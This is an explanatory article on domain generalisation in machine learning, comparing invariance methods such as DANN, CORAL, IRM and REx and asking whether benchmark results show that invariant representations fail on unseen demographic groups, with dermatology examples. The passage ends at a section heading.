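# Whether domain generalisation benchmarks show that invariant representations fail to generalise to unseen demographic groups

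## The claim and the steps it rests on

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a further source that supplied no training data. The sources, called domains or environments, may be hospitals, countries, cameras, image styles or groups of people. Many training methods push the model towards invariant features, meaning features that behave the same way in every training domain, in the hope that they will also work in the next one. Since 2020, large comparisons have mostly found that these methods do no better than ordinary training. The stronger claim that invariant features fail on demographic groups absent from the training data follows from this result only with several further premises.

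Models that diagnose skin conditions from photographs can do worse on skin tones missing from their training data. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, gathered 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases. Annotators labelled nearly all of them by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale from lightest (1) to darkest (6). The team trained a neural network on the 7,755 images of types 1 and 2 and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified the condition in 15.9% of type 3 images, 14.2% of type 4, 10.1% of type 5 and 9.0% of type 6, where random guessing would score 0.9%. A network trained on types 5 and 6 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 12.9% on type 4 and 4.4% on type 1, though its lower scores partly reflect its smaller training set of 2,168 images. Neither network was trained with an invariance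 method, so the experiment does not test whether such methods help.

### The basic terms

Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both build on this definition. In the skin example, X is a photograph and Y is the name of a condition. Two domains are different if their joint distributions differ in any respect, so the term is very broad. It covers the difference between photographs of light skin and photographs of dark skin, and also the difference between photographs of dogs and cartoons of dogs.

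Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training examples from all domains and looks for the predictor f with the smallest average error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i),$$

where n is the number of examples and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is on one of them. The formula has no place for the domain an example came from.

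Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the predictor as two functions in sequence, f = w∘φ. The function φ turns the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and w turns that list into a label. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give the example of a photograph of a skin lesion, where some pixels show the lesion and others show the pigmentation of the skin around it. A representation may carry information about both. An invariance method adds a penalty during training for features or predictors that differ between the training domains. If the domains are skin tones, the penalty is meant to remove the information about pigmentation and keep the information about the lesion.

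In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from the training domains, and out-of-domain accuracy is its accuracy on examples from the held-out domain. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, call the difference the shift gap:

shift gap = out-of-domain accuracy − in-domain accuracy.

A model that scores 90% at home and 80% away has a shift gap of −10 points.

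The number is easy to misread because the held-out domain may simply be harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Where they can, they train a second model on a mixture that includes some data from the test domain, and compare the two models on the same test examples. In the skin data, when Groh and colleagues held out a random fifth of the images, so that all six skin types were present in training, the network scored 28.9% on type 5 and only 15.8% on type 1, although the atlases hold far more pictures of light skin. The type 5 images were evidently easier, so the fall from 28.9% to 10.1% on that type is a fair measure of what the network loses there when types 3 to 6 are missing from training. It still overstates the effect somewhat, because the network trained on all types also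 had about 5,000 more images.

Domains can differ in three basic ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. In label shift, the share of each label, p(y), changes; for a disease, this share is its prevalence. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input can now have a different correct label. Gardner and colleagues note that nearly every real shift is an unknown mixture of the three.

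Duan and colleagues describe one such mixture at an American online retailer. In September 2013, the firm trained a model to predict which customers would leave, meaning they would not buy again within a year. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. The firm applied the model to customers who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014. It had launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October 2012. The later customers were a different mix of people (covariate shift), and large emailed discounts, previously associated with leaving, were now associated with staying (concept shift). The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer, fell from 0.729 to 0.676, where 0.5 is chance.

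Patient groups differ in similar ways. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, separate differences in prevalence, in presentation and in annotation, with a medical example of each:

- Prevalence: unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
- Presentation: referral policies for ultrasound vary from place to place, so patients in one place reach the scanner at a later stage and the same disease looks different.
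- Annotation: a language model extracts the diagnoses from radiology reports and does so less reliably for reports in some languages.

The categories overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a visible sign appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If one person in ten has the disease, the probability that someone with the sign has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If three in ten have it, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The sign has the same biological relationship to the disease in both populations, but the difference in prevalence alone changes p(y|x), so the best prediction differs too.

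### Unseen groups and rare groups

Most of what researchers know about unequal performance concerns groups that are present in the training data but rare. Large collections of skin-lesion images contain few pictures of darker skin, and a meta-analysis by Tjiu and Lu (2025), *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an AUROC of 0.89 on Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 and 0.82 on types 4 to 6. The disadvantage is not specific to dark skin. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on White Americans.

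Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" to mean that every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. In this strict sense, an unseen demographic group is one defined by race, sex, age, skin tone, disability or a similar attribute that has no members in the training data. Some cases fall in between, such as a group with a handful of training examples. Usage varies, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *BREEDS (2020)*, a set of image benchmarks, uses "subpopulation shift" for subpopulations that are missing from training altogether.

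The available remedies depend on this difference. A developer with a few hundred images of dark skin can give each of them more weight, which is impossible with no images. In one *WILDS* task on toxic online comments, giving more weight to the worst-served group raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, but it addresses groups that are under-represented in training, so its results may not apply to groups with no training data.

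A developer may also have unlabelled inputs from the new group, such as a clinic's archive of undiagnosed photographs. Researchers call this setting domain adaptation. The photographs show how the new inputs differ from the old ones, and a method can try to align the two sets of features. Domain generalisation is harder because it doesn't allow even unlabelled inputs from the new group. Some of its methods nevertheless come from domain adaptation, including CORAL, which matches the averages and covariances of features across domains.

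### Three meanings of "fail"

"Invariant representations fail to generalise" can mean that an invariance method does no better than ERM on the held-out domain, that the model does much worse there than on data from its training domains (a large negative shift gap), or that its predictions are no better than always giving the most common answer (the majority-class baseline). If 90% of lesions are benign, a program that always answers "benign" is 90% accurate but detects no malignant lesions. *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias (2024)* first compares its two models with this baseline, and both beat it.

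The three do not always agree in practice. A tie with ERM can mean that both models do well in the new domain or that both do badly. The shift gap can also mislead. Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness tended to shrink the gap by lowering in-domain accuracy, without raising accuracy in the new domain.

Whether a network has generalised poorly depends heavily on the baseline. Groh and colleagues trained a network on skin types 1 and 2, and it reached 9.0% accuracy on type 6. The same architecture reached 15.5% when trained on all types. Still, 9.0% is better than random guessing, and probably better than always predicting the most common condition, since no condition accounts for more than about 4% of the images. The experiment did not include an invariance method, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

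### The argument in five steps

Written out, the inference from benchmarks to demographic groups runs as follows.

1. On the standard benchmarks, invariance methods do not beat ERM.
2. The comparisons behind that result are sound.
3. The models that came out of the invariance methods did become invariant.
4. The domains in the benchmarks stand in for demographic groups.
5. So invariant representations fail on unseen demographic groups.

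Step 1 rests mainly on two studies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and concluded that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat every other method they tested. Koh and colleagues found much the same with more realistic data.

Step 2 is separate because every method has settings to choose, and in domain generalisation nobody has data from the test domain to choose them with. Any rule for picking one model out of many runs therefore assumes something about how the new domain resembles the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method without such a rule incomplete. If the rule suits some methods better than others, the ranking partly reflects the rule.

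Step 3 draws a conclusion about invariant representations from benchmark scores for the training methods that aim to produce them. The invariance penalty is one term in the training objective, added to the ordinary error, and a weak penalty may leave the features nearly unchanged. If a model never became invariant, its low score is evidence about the method but little evidence about invariance. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms (2021)*, many algorithms do produce matching features across the training domains, but the features no longer match on the unseen domain. Anyone who asserts step 3 therefore has to specify whether they mean invariance across the training domains or invariance that also holds on the unseen one.

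A model's trouble with cartoons, or with a new hospital's microscope slides, may or may not predict its trouble with a new group of people. That depends on which of the three shifts is present in each case, and how strong it is. Step 4 looks natural because the mathematics is the same whatever the domains are, but the shared mathematics doesn't settle this question. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020), for example, takes techniques that hide sex or race from a classifier and applies them with the domain in place of the sensitive attribute. Its motivating case is a model that learns from patients near large research hospitals and then has to serve a small, remote population with no training data, which the paper treats as a question of fairness.

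The move to step 5 also requires "fail" to mean the same thing in both steps. In step 1, it means failing to beat ERM. Most people who hear step 5 will take "fail" to mean that the new group gets much less accurate predictions, or predictions that are no use to it.

Each of steps 1 to 4 is tested below. Researchers can also avoid relying on step 4 by holding out a real demographic group and measuring performance on it, as a few have done.

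## What it means for a representation to be invariant

Researchers use "invariant" for at least three properties, but the word appears in steps 1 and 3 of that argument as if it named only one. A representation can have one of these properties without the others, and the methods in the benchmarks are not all designed to achieve the same one.

### Three properties

In this section, P_d is the data distribution in domain d, φ(X) is the set of features a model computes from the input X, and Y is the label.

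- Marginal invariance: $P_d(\phi(X))$ is the same for every d. The features alone give no clue to the domain an example came from.
- Conditional invariance: $P_d(\phi(X)\mid Y=y)$ is the same for every d, for each label y. Among people who have a disease, the features look alike in every domain, and the same holds among people who don't have it.
- Invariant prediction: $P_d(Y\mid\phi(X))$ is the same for every d. Two people with the same features have the same probability of disease whatever their domain, so a single classifier w on top of the features is the best one everywhere.

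Suppose a disease has a prevalence of 10% in one group of patients and 30% in another, and a feature is 1 for every ill person and 0 for everyone else. The feature has conditional invariance, because all ill people have a 1 and all healthy people have a 0 in both groups. It also gives invariant prediction, because a 1 always means disease and a 0 always means no disease, whichever group the person is in. But it lacks marginal invariance, because 10% of one group and 30% of the other have a 1. Training that enforces marginal invariance would therefore push the model away from this feature, even though no feature could predict the disease better.

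Three other features combine the properties differently. One is the visible sign from the previous section, which appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. Another is exposure to a dust that causes the disease in half of exposed people, where nobody gets the disease without exposure. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have been exposed, the prevalences are again 10% and 30%. The third is a constant that equals 0 for everybody.

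| Feature | Marginal invariance | Conditional invariance | Invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | No: 10% and 30% have a 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The visible sign | No: 17% and 31% have it | Yes | No: it means a 47% or a 77% chance of disease |
| The exposure | No: 20% and 60% have had it | No: 11% and 43% of healthy people have had it | Yes |
| A constant | Yes | Yes | No: the best guess is 10% or 30% |

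The constant has both kinds of matching and is worthless, which is why every method below keeps the prediction error in its objective.

Prevalence determines which of these properties can hold together. The joint distribution of features and labels is $P_d(\phi(X)\mid Y)\,P_d(Y)$, so if all domains have the same prevalence, conditional invariance implies both marginal invariance and invariant prediction. If prevalence differs, marginal invariance and invariant prediction cannot both hold. A group's prevalence is the average of $P_d(Y = 1\mid \phi(X))$ over its feature distribution, so two groups with the same feature distribution and the same $P_d(Y = 1\mid \phi(X))$ would have the same prevalence.

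Papers use the term "invariant representation" differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) reserve it for marginal and conditional matching, and call a representation "equipredictive" when P_d(Y | φ(X)) is constant across domains. Under that usage, claims about invariant representations don't cover IRM or REx. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), however, lists IRM, CORAL, MMD, DANN and CDANN together under "domain invariance". The meaning of a claim that invariance failed on a benchmark therefore depends on which property the method was meant to achieve.

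### Matching the features: DANN, CORAL and MMD

The methods that aim at marginal invariance are the oldest, and they came from domain adaptation, which allows unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced DANN. To the usual feature extractor φ and label classifier w it adds a domain classifier c, which tries to tell from the features which domain an example came from. The objective is

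$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{c}\ \ L_{\text{label}}(w\circ\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\phi),$$

where L_label is the error in predicting labels, L_domain is the error in predicting domains, and λ is the penalty weight. One training step runs like this:

1. The network computes features for a batch of examples from each domain.
2. From the same features, w predicts the label and c predicts the domain.
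3. The training algorithm adjusts w to lower the label error and c to lower the domain error.
4. It adjusts φ to lower the label error and to *raise* the domain error.

The opposite signs in steps 3 and 4 make the procedure adversarial. Ganin and colleagues implement them with a "gradient reversal layer" between φ and c. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient (the signal used to adjust each part of the network) by −1 on the way back, so standard software can train all the parts together.

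The domain classifier can also be used to estimate the distance between two domains. If the best available classifier tells them apart with error rate ε, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. A weak classifier can underestimate the distance, since it may miss differences that a stronger one would find.

In a toy test, Ganin and colleagues trained a small network on 300 labelled points that formed two interlocking crescents, and gave it 300 unlabelled points from the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. The network classified every point correctly when trained with DANN, but misclassified some of the rotated points with ordinary training. However, DANN had access to the rotated points during training. In domain generalisation, the domain classifier can only learn to tell the training domains apart, such as hospitals A and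 B, and never sees data from the test domain, hospital C.

CORAL needs no second classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrix of the features in each domain, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For k features and two domains with covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

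The double bars with the F denote the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. Training minimises the label error plus λ times this number. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested also matches the averages of the features. For the feature that equals the true label, with its prevalences of 10% and 30%, the covariance part of the penalty is 0.0036 and the squared difference of the averages is 0.04, so CORAL, like DANN, penalises a perfect feature.

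MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions through a similarity score k(a, b) between two feature vectors, which statisticians call a kernel. If a and a′ are random examples from one domain and b and b′ from the other, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much more examples resemble others from their own domain than they resemble examples from the other domain. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With the plain product a·b as the kernel, the result is the squared distance between the averages. Sun and Saenko note that CORAL is similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel, so the two methods differ mainly in how much of the distribution they compare.

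### Matching within each label: CDANN

By 2018 several teams had moved from marginal to conditional invariance. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) adds two penalties that match the features separately for each label. Its guarantee that the joint distribution matches fully holds only if P(Y) is the same in the training and test domains.

CDANN is the adversarial counterpart, a conditional DANN. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), it trains one label classifier and, for |Y| possible labels, |Y| + 1 domain classifiers. One domain classifier works on each label, so in the disease example one tries to tell the groups apart among ill people and another among healthy people. The extra one works on all examples together, after reweighting that gives every label the same share in each domain. The objective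 has the same form as DANN's, with a sum in place of the single domain error:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{c_1,\dots,c_{|Y|},\,c_0}\ \ L_{\text{label}}-\lambda\Big(\sum_{y}L^{\,y}_{\text{domain}}(c_y\circ\phi)+L^{\,\text{reweighted}}_{\text{domain}}(c_0\circ\phi)\Big).$$

The feature that equals the true label now incurs no penalty. All ill people have a 1, so c₁ can do no better than chance, and after the reweighting both groups have the same share of 1s. The visible sign also incurs no penalty, even though the best prediction from it differs between the groups. Implementations vary. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* describes CDANN as a domain classifier that also takes the predicted class into account.

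### Keeping the best predictor the same: IRM

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, aimed at invariant prediction directly. Their motivating case is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and camels by sand, and then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass is strong in both but not constant, and the method should discard it for that reason. Write R_d(f) for the average error of a predictor f in domain d. The ideal form of IRM is

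$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

The goal is to find features and a classifier with low total error across domains, such that no other classifier on those features would have lower error in any single domain.

A small example with one cause and one effect shows what the constraint does. A quantity X₁, with variance σ², influences the label, here a number: Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ². The label in turn influences a second quantity, X₂ = Y + noise, where this noise has variance 1. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both domains. From X₂ alone it is 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other, so only X₁ gives invariant prediction. Yet X₂ predicts far better in the training domains,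 with an average squared error just under 1, against 10 and 20 for X₁. ERM therefore relies on X₂ and fails in any new domain where something else determines X₂. Marginal matching doesn't help, since X₁ has twice the variance in one domain as in the other.

The constraint puts one optimisation inside another, which is too expensive for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it in several moves. They turn the constraint into a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each domain. The obvious measure, the distance between w and the domain's own best classifier, jumps abruptly at exactly the solution they want, so they measure instead how strongly the domain's error would change if w changed. They also note that φ can absorb any change to w, and so they fix w at the number 1. What remains is IRMv1:

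$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_d \Big[R_d(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot\phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here φ produces the prediction itself. The penalty is the squared slope of the error with respect to w, a number that multiplies all predictions, measured at w = 1. If the slope is zero in every domain, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any of them. In the example, the penalty for the prediction X₁ is zero in both domains, while the penalty for 0.952·X₂ is zero where σ² = 10 and about 3.3 where σ² = 20.

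IRMv1 is weaker than the ideal in two ways. It compares average labels given the features, whereas full invariance compares their whole distribution, though the two are the same for yes/no labels. It also tests only whether rescaling the network's output would help, when the best classifier for a domain might have a different shape. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every input passes the IRMv1 test even if the average label is not 0, because rescaling 0 leaves it unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the ordinary error term to rule this out. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, treat the ideal, the version where w is a single number, and IRMv1 as three separate objectives. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the IRM constraint as a proxy for an invariant P(Y | φ(X)). A poor score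 for IRMv1 is therefore evidence against the ideal only to the extent that IRMv1 approximates it.

### Equal errors and worst-case errors: REx and Group DRO

Krueger and colleagues leave the features alone and work on the errors. REx, short for risk extrapolation, rests on the idea that a predictor which uses a stable relationship should do about equally well in every domain, while one that uses colour or pasture will do better where the shortcut is more reliable. The practical version, V-REx, adds the variance of the errors in the m training domains:

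$$\sum_{d=1}^{m}R_d(f)+\beta\,\text{Var}\{R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\}.$$

Each training step computes the average error in each domain and the variance of those averages, then adjusts the whole network to lower their sum. This can worsen predictions in the easiest domain.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) is a close relative that does not ask for invariance. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the error of whichever predefined group currently has the highest:

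$$\min_f\ \max_d\ R_d(f).$$

The formula does not compare features or best predictors across groups, so a model may treat two groups quite differently and still score well, provided neither error is large. Sagawa and colleagues found that the objective had no effect by itself in very large networks, because these can fit all their training data, which brings the worst group's training error as close to zero as the average. With strong regularisation or early stopping, which keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Those groups were all present in training, so the gains concern rare groups, not unseen ones.

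A second version of REx, MM-REx, makes the relation between REx and group DRO exact. Group DRO in effect minimises the worst weighted average of the training errors, with weights between 0 and 1. MM-REx also allows negative weights. With errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the worst weighted average under group DRO is 0.4. If weights may go down to −1, the worst case is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, the error one would expect if the difference between the domains continued in the same direction. As the lower limit falls towards minus infinity, the worst case stays small only if the errors are equal.

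Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green, shows what the difference can do. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. Krueger and colleagues report these accuracies:

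| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Like ERM, Group DRO fails because relying on colour gives a low error in both training domains, including the worse one. Some of the scores come from settings tuned on the test domain, so the table is better evidence that the penalties can work than that a developer would get them to work.

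Equal errors are also not the same as invariant prediction. In the example with X₁ and X₂, predicting from X₁ gives errors of 10 and 20 because one domain is noisier, so V-REx penalises it heavily (the variance is 25). Predicting from X₂ gives nearly equal errors and almost no penalty, so V-REx picks X₂, the wrong feature, while IRM correctly picks X₁. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report poor results for REx on such tasks. REx did better than IRM on variants of Colored MNIST where the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training domains. Whether REx or IRM suits demographic groups better depends partly on whether some groups are harder to diagnose for reasons no model can remove.

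Both papers discuss a link with fairness. In the dialogue that closes the IRM paper, a character suggests treating groups of people as environments, so that the best way to treat individuals with the same relevant features would be the same in every group. Krueger and colleagues point out that some fairness researchers had already proposed defining fairness as equal error across groups. Those researchers treat equal error as the goal, whereas REx uses it to generalise to unseen domains.

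### The penalty weight, and the need for two domains

Each of these penalties has a weight, λ or β, and when the weight is zero the method is ERM. As the weight grows, the difference between the training domains shrinks, but so does accuracy on them, and a very large weight may produce something like the constant feature. Sun and Saenko warn that a network trained on the CORAL penalty alone could map every image to a single point. They set λ so that the penalty and the label error were about equal by the end of training. On one pair of domains from a standard set of photographs of office objects, the final distance between the domains' features was at least 100 times larger without the penalty than with it. The penalty raised average accuracy over the six pairings of source and target only from 70.1% to 72.1%.

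The right penalty weight, λ, can be far from 1. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the two errors of X₁ add up to 30. The most invariant multiple of X₂, about 0.97, has errors that add up to roughly 2 and an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.7. IRMv1 therefore scores X₁ as better only when λ exceeds roughly 40. With a smaller weight, it still selects the unstable feature, X₂.

With only one training domain, the penalties have no effect. DANN's domain classifier has only one possible output, CORAL and MMD have no second distribution to compare, and the variance of a single number is zero. Group DRO also has no effect, because the worst domain is the only domain. IRMv1 still has a slope to measure, but ordinary training already makes it zero, because rescaling can't improve the best predictor for a domain. With only the σ² = 10 domain, 0.952·X₂ passes the test and has a tenth of the error of X₁.

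Learning an invariant representation requires at least two training domains, and they have to differ in the right respect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing about stability. If colour had agreed with the label in 90% of images in both training domains of Colored MNIST, no penalty would have identified colour as unstable. For linear models, they prove that a representation that is invariant across enough sufficiently different training domains is invariant across all domains. With ten causal features, the number required is two if the representation keeps all ten dimensions and 20 if it keeps only one. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models, though two domains often sufficed in their experiments. A developer who has photographs of only skin types 1 and 2 could treat these as two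 domains, but the penalty would then act on whatever differs between those two types, which may not be what distinguishes type 6.

### Revisions since 2025

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) treats the penalties as one family by looking at how the error in each domain responds to small changes in the classifier w. IRM and several related methods match the first derivative of the error across domains. CORAL matches the second derivative, even though its formula uses only features. This is easiest to see with a linear classifier and squared error, where the second derivative is twice the matrix of average products of the features, which is used to compute a covariance. Chen and colleagues prove that matching such derivatives limits the loss in a new domain, and propose a method that matches both.

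Their proof assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. They defend this by noting that a mixture of enough bell curves can approximate almost any smooth distribution. That is true when one is free to choose the bell curves, but here the components are the few domains in the training data. A group with no members in any of those domains is not a mixture of them, so the guarantee applies much better to a change in group proportions than to an unseen group.

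*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) revises IRMv1 by applying REx's extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty instead of to the errors. It reports that this change can also strengthen other variants of IRM.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask what each penalty does to a shortcut, a feature that predicts well only under the training conditions, as the weight rises. They borrow the mathematics that physicists use for magnets losing their magnetism with heat. Their simplest model has one feature with predictive signal a, sensitivity to the domain γ, and two constants, μ for the ordinary pull of training towards small weights and m for the curvature of the error. Some penalties, such as matching the averages of the features, act on the feature's weight in the network. The strength with which the trained model uses the feature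 is then

$$\frac{\max\{0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda\gamma)}\}}{m}.$$

Others, V-REx among them, act on the final prediction and give roughly

$$\frac{\max\{0,\ |a|-\mu\}}{m+\lambda\gamma}.$$

Set a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, and m and γ to 1. Without a penalty, the strength is 0.4. Under the first formula it reaches exactly zero at λ = 2.4. Under the second it is still 0.12 at that weight, and it never reaches zero. A stable feature with the same signal but a tenth of the sensitivity would survive the first kind of penalty up to λ = 24, so any weight between 2.4 and 24 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. The predictions for the named methods are:

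| Method | What happens to a shortcut as the weight rises |
|---|---|
| MMD on averages; CORAL on averages and covariances | Disappears at a finite weight |
| CORAL on covariances only; V-REx | Shrinks steadily without disappearing |
| IRMv1 | May shrink unevenly, with sharp drops at large weights |
| DANN | Unstable, with large differences between runs |
| Group DRO | Shrinks at small weights, then may level off above zero |

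Simulations, small neural networks and a test with handwritten digits agreed with these patterns, but the range of useful weights depended on the amount of data. The penalties damaged stable features at lower weights with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192. Wang and colleagues also note that developers cannot tell from a finite number of training domains alone which features are sensitive to the domain, so in practice they do not know the limits of the useful range and have to search for a weight by trial.

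## Why invariant features should transfer, and where the argument breaks

Tuning a penalty weight makes sense only if the features that survive the penalty also work in domains that supplied no data. The reason to expect this is an argument about causes, which Arjovsky and colleagues built on earlier work in causal inference:

1. Some features have a causal relation to the label, and others only tend to occur with it. A cow's shape is part of what makes it a cow, while the pasture behind it depends on where the photographer stood.
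2. Causal relations stay the same when circumstances change, and mere associations vary.
3. The features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain are therefore the causal ones.
4. A predictor built on those features will therefore also work in a new domain.

The idea that causal relations are stable has a long history in philosophy and physics. Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the IRM paper, draws on it in *Against All Likelihood* to argue that invariance is a better mark of truth than probability. The paper follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in defining an objective fact as one that does not change under any admissible transformation. For example, the length of a fast-moving object depends on who measures it, but the space-time interval between two events is the same for every observer. Good predictions within one range of conditions are weaker evidence of truth.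 Newtonian physics predicts well at everyday speeds because its answers there nearly match those of relativity.

The definition depends heavily on the word "admissible". Before testing a relation for invariance, researchers have to decide which changes of circumstance should leave it unchanged. With demographic groups, the dispute is often over whether moving from one group to another is such a change.

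### The worked example

The argument is strongest in the example from the previous section, where X₁ causes the label Y and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance s², which is the only quantity that differs between the domains.

The best multiplier for predicting one quantity from another is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. For X₁ that is s²/s² = 1, whatever the domain. For X₂, the covariance with Y is the variance of Y, which is 2s², and the variance of X₂ is 2s² + 1. The best multiplier is therefore

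$$\frac{2s^2}{2s^2+1}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tfrac12},$$

or 2/3 where s² = 1 and 8/9 where s² = 4.

A model that can use both quantities does best in a given domain with a weight of 1/(s² + 1) on X₁ and s²/(s² + 1) on X₂. If ERM pools equal amounts of data from domains with s² = 1 and s² = 4, it arrives at the weights for the average, s² = 2.5, which are 0.29 and 0.71. The average squared errors are then as follows:

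| Domain | ERM | X₁ alone | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, s² = 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 2 |
| Training, s² = 4 | 0.84 | 4 | 8 |
| New, s² = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New, s² = 1, with X₂ stuck at 10 | 52.5 | 1 | 2 |

ERM has lower error than the rule Ŷ = X₁ in both training domains but higher error in both new ones, where it does worse than a constant guess. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that Ŷ = X₁ is the only rule whose worst-case error stays finite, since X₂ could be fixed at any value, however large. The training errors illustrate Lopez-Paz's warning that a model of the true process can fit the training data worse than a model of accidental patterns.

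The causal rule is stable, but its error rises from 1 to 4 between the training domains. A developer who saw the error quadruple in a new group might conclude that the features had stopped working there, even though the predictor was perfectly invariant. A large shift gap alone therefore can't show that invariance failed.

### Which changes the argument allows

Arjovsky and colleagues' causal argument covers only domains produced by what they call "valid interventions". These can change the processes that generate X₁ and X₂ in any way that doesn't create a causal loop. They can also vary the noise in Y within a finite range, but they must leave the average of Y, given its causes, unchanged.

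A demographic group can differ in how common the causes are, or in what else accompanies the label, and still satisfy these conditions, as long as the same causes produce the same label on average. The dust from the previous section makes half of exposed people ill. A group with 60% exposure instead of 20% would still satisfy the conditions. But if the dust made only a quarter of a group's exposed members ill, the group would violate them, and a model that learned "exposed means a 50% risk" would overestimate the risk for every exposed member.

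The labels can change in the same way even when the biology doesn't. If software extracts diagnoses less reliably from reports in some languages, the process that produces the recorded label differs for patients with reports in those languages. Training data from other groups can't reveal either kind of change, so detecting it requires outside knowledge or data from the new group. Survey data with a racial or social group held out, discussed below, show how well causal features transfer in practice.

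### Too few domains to identify the stable features

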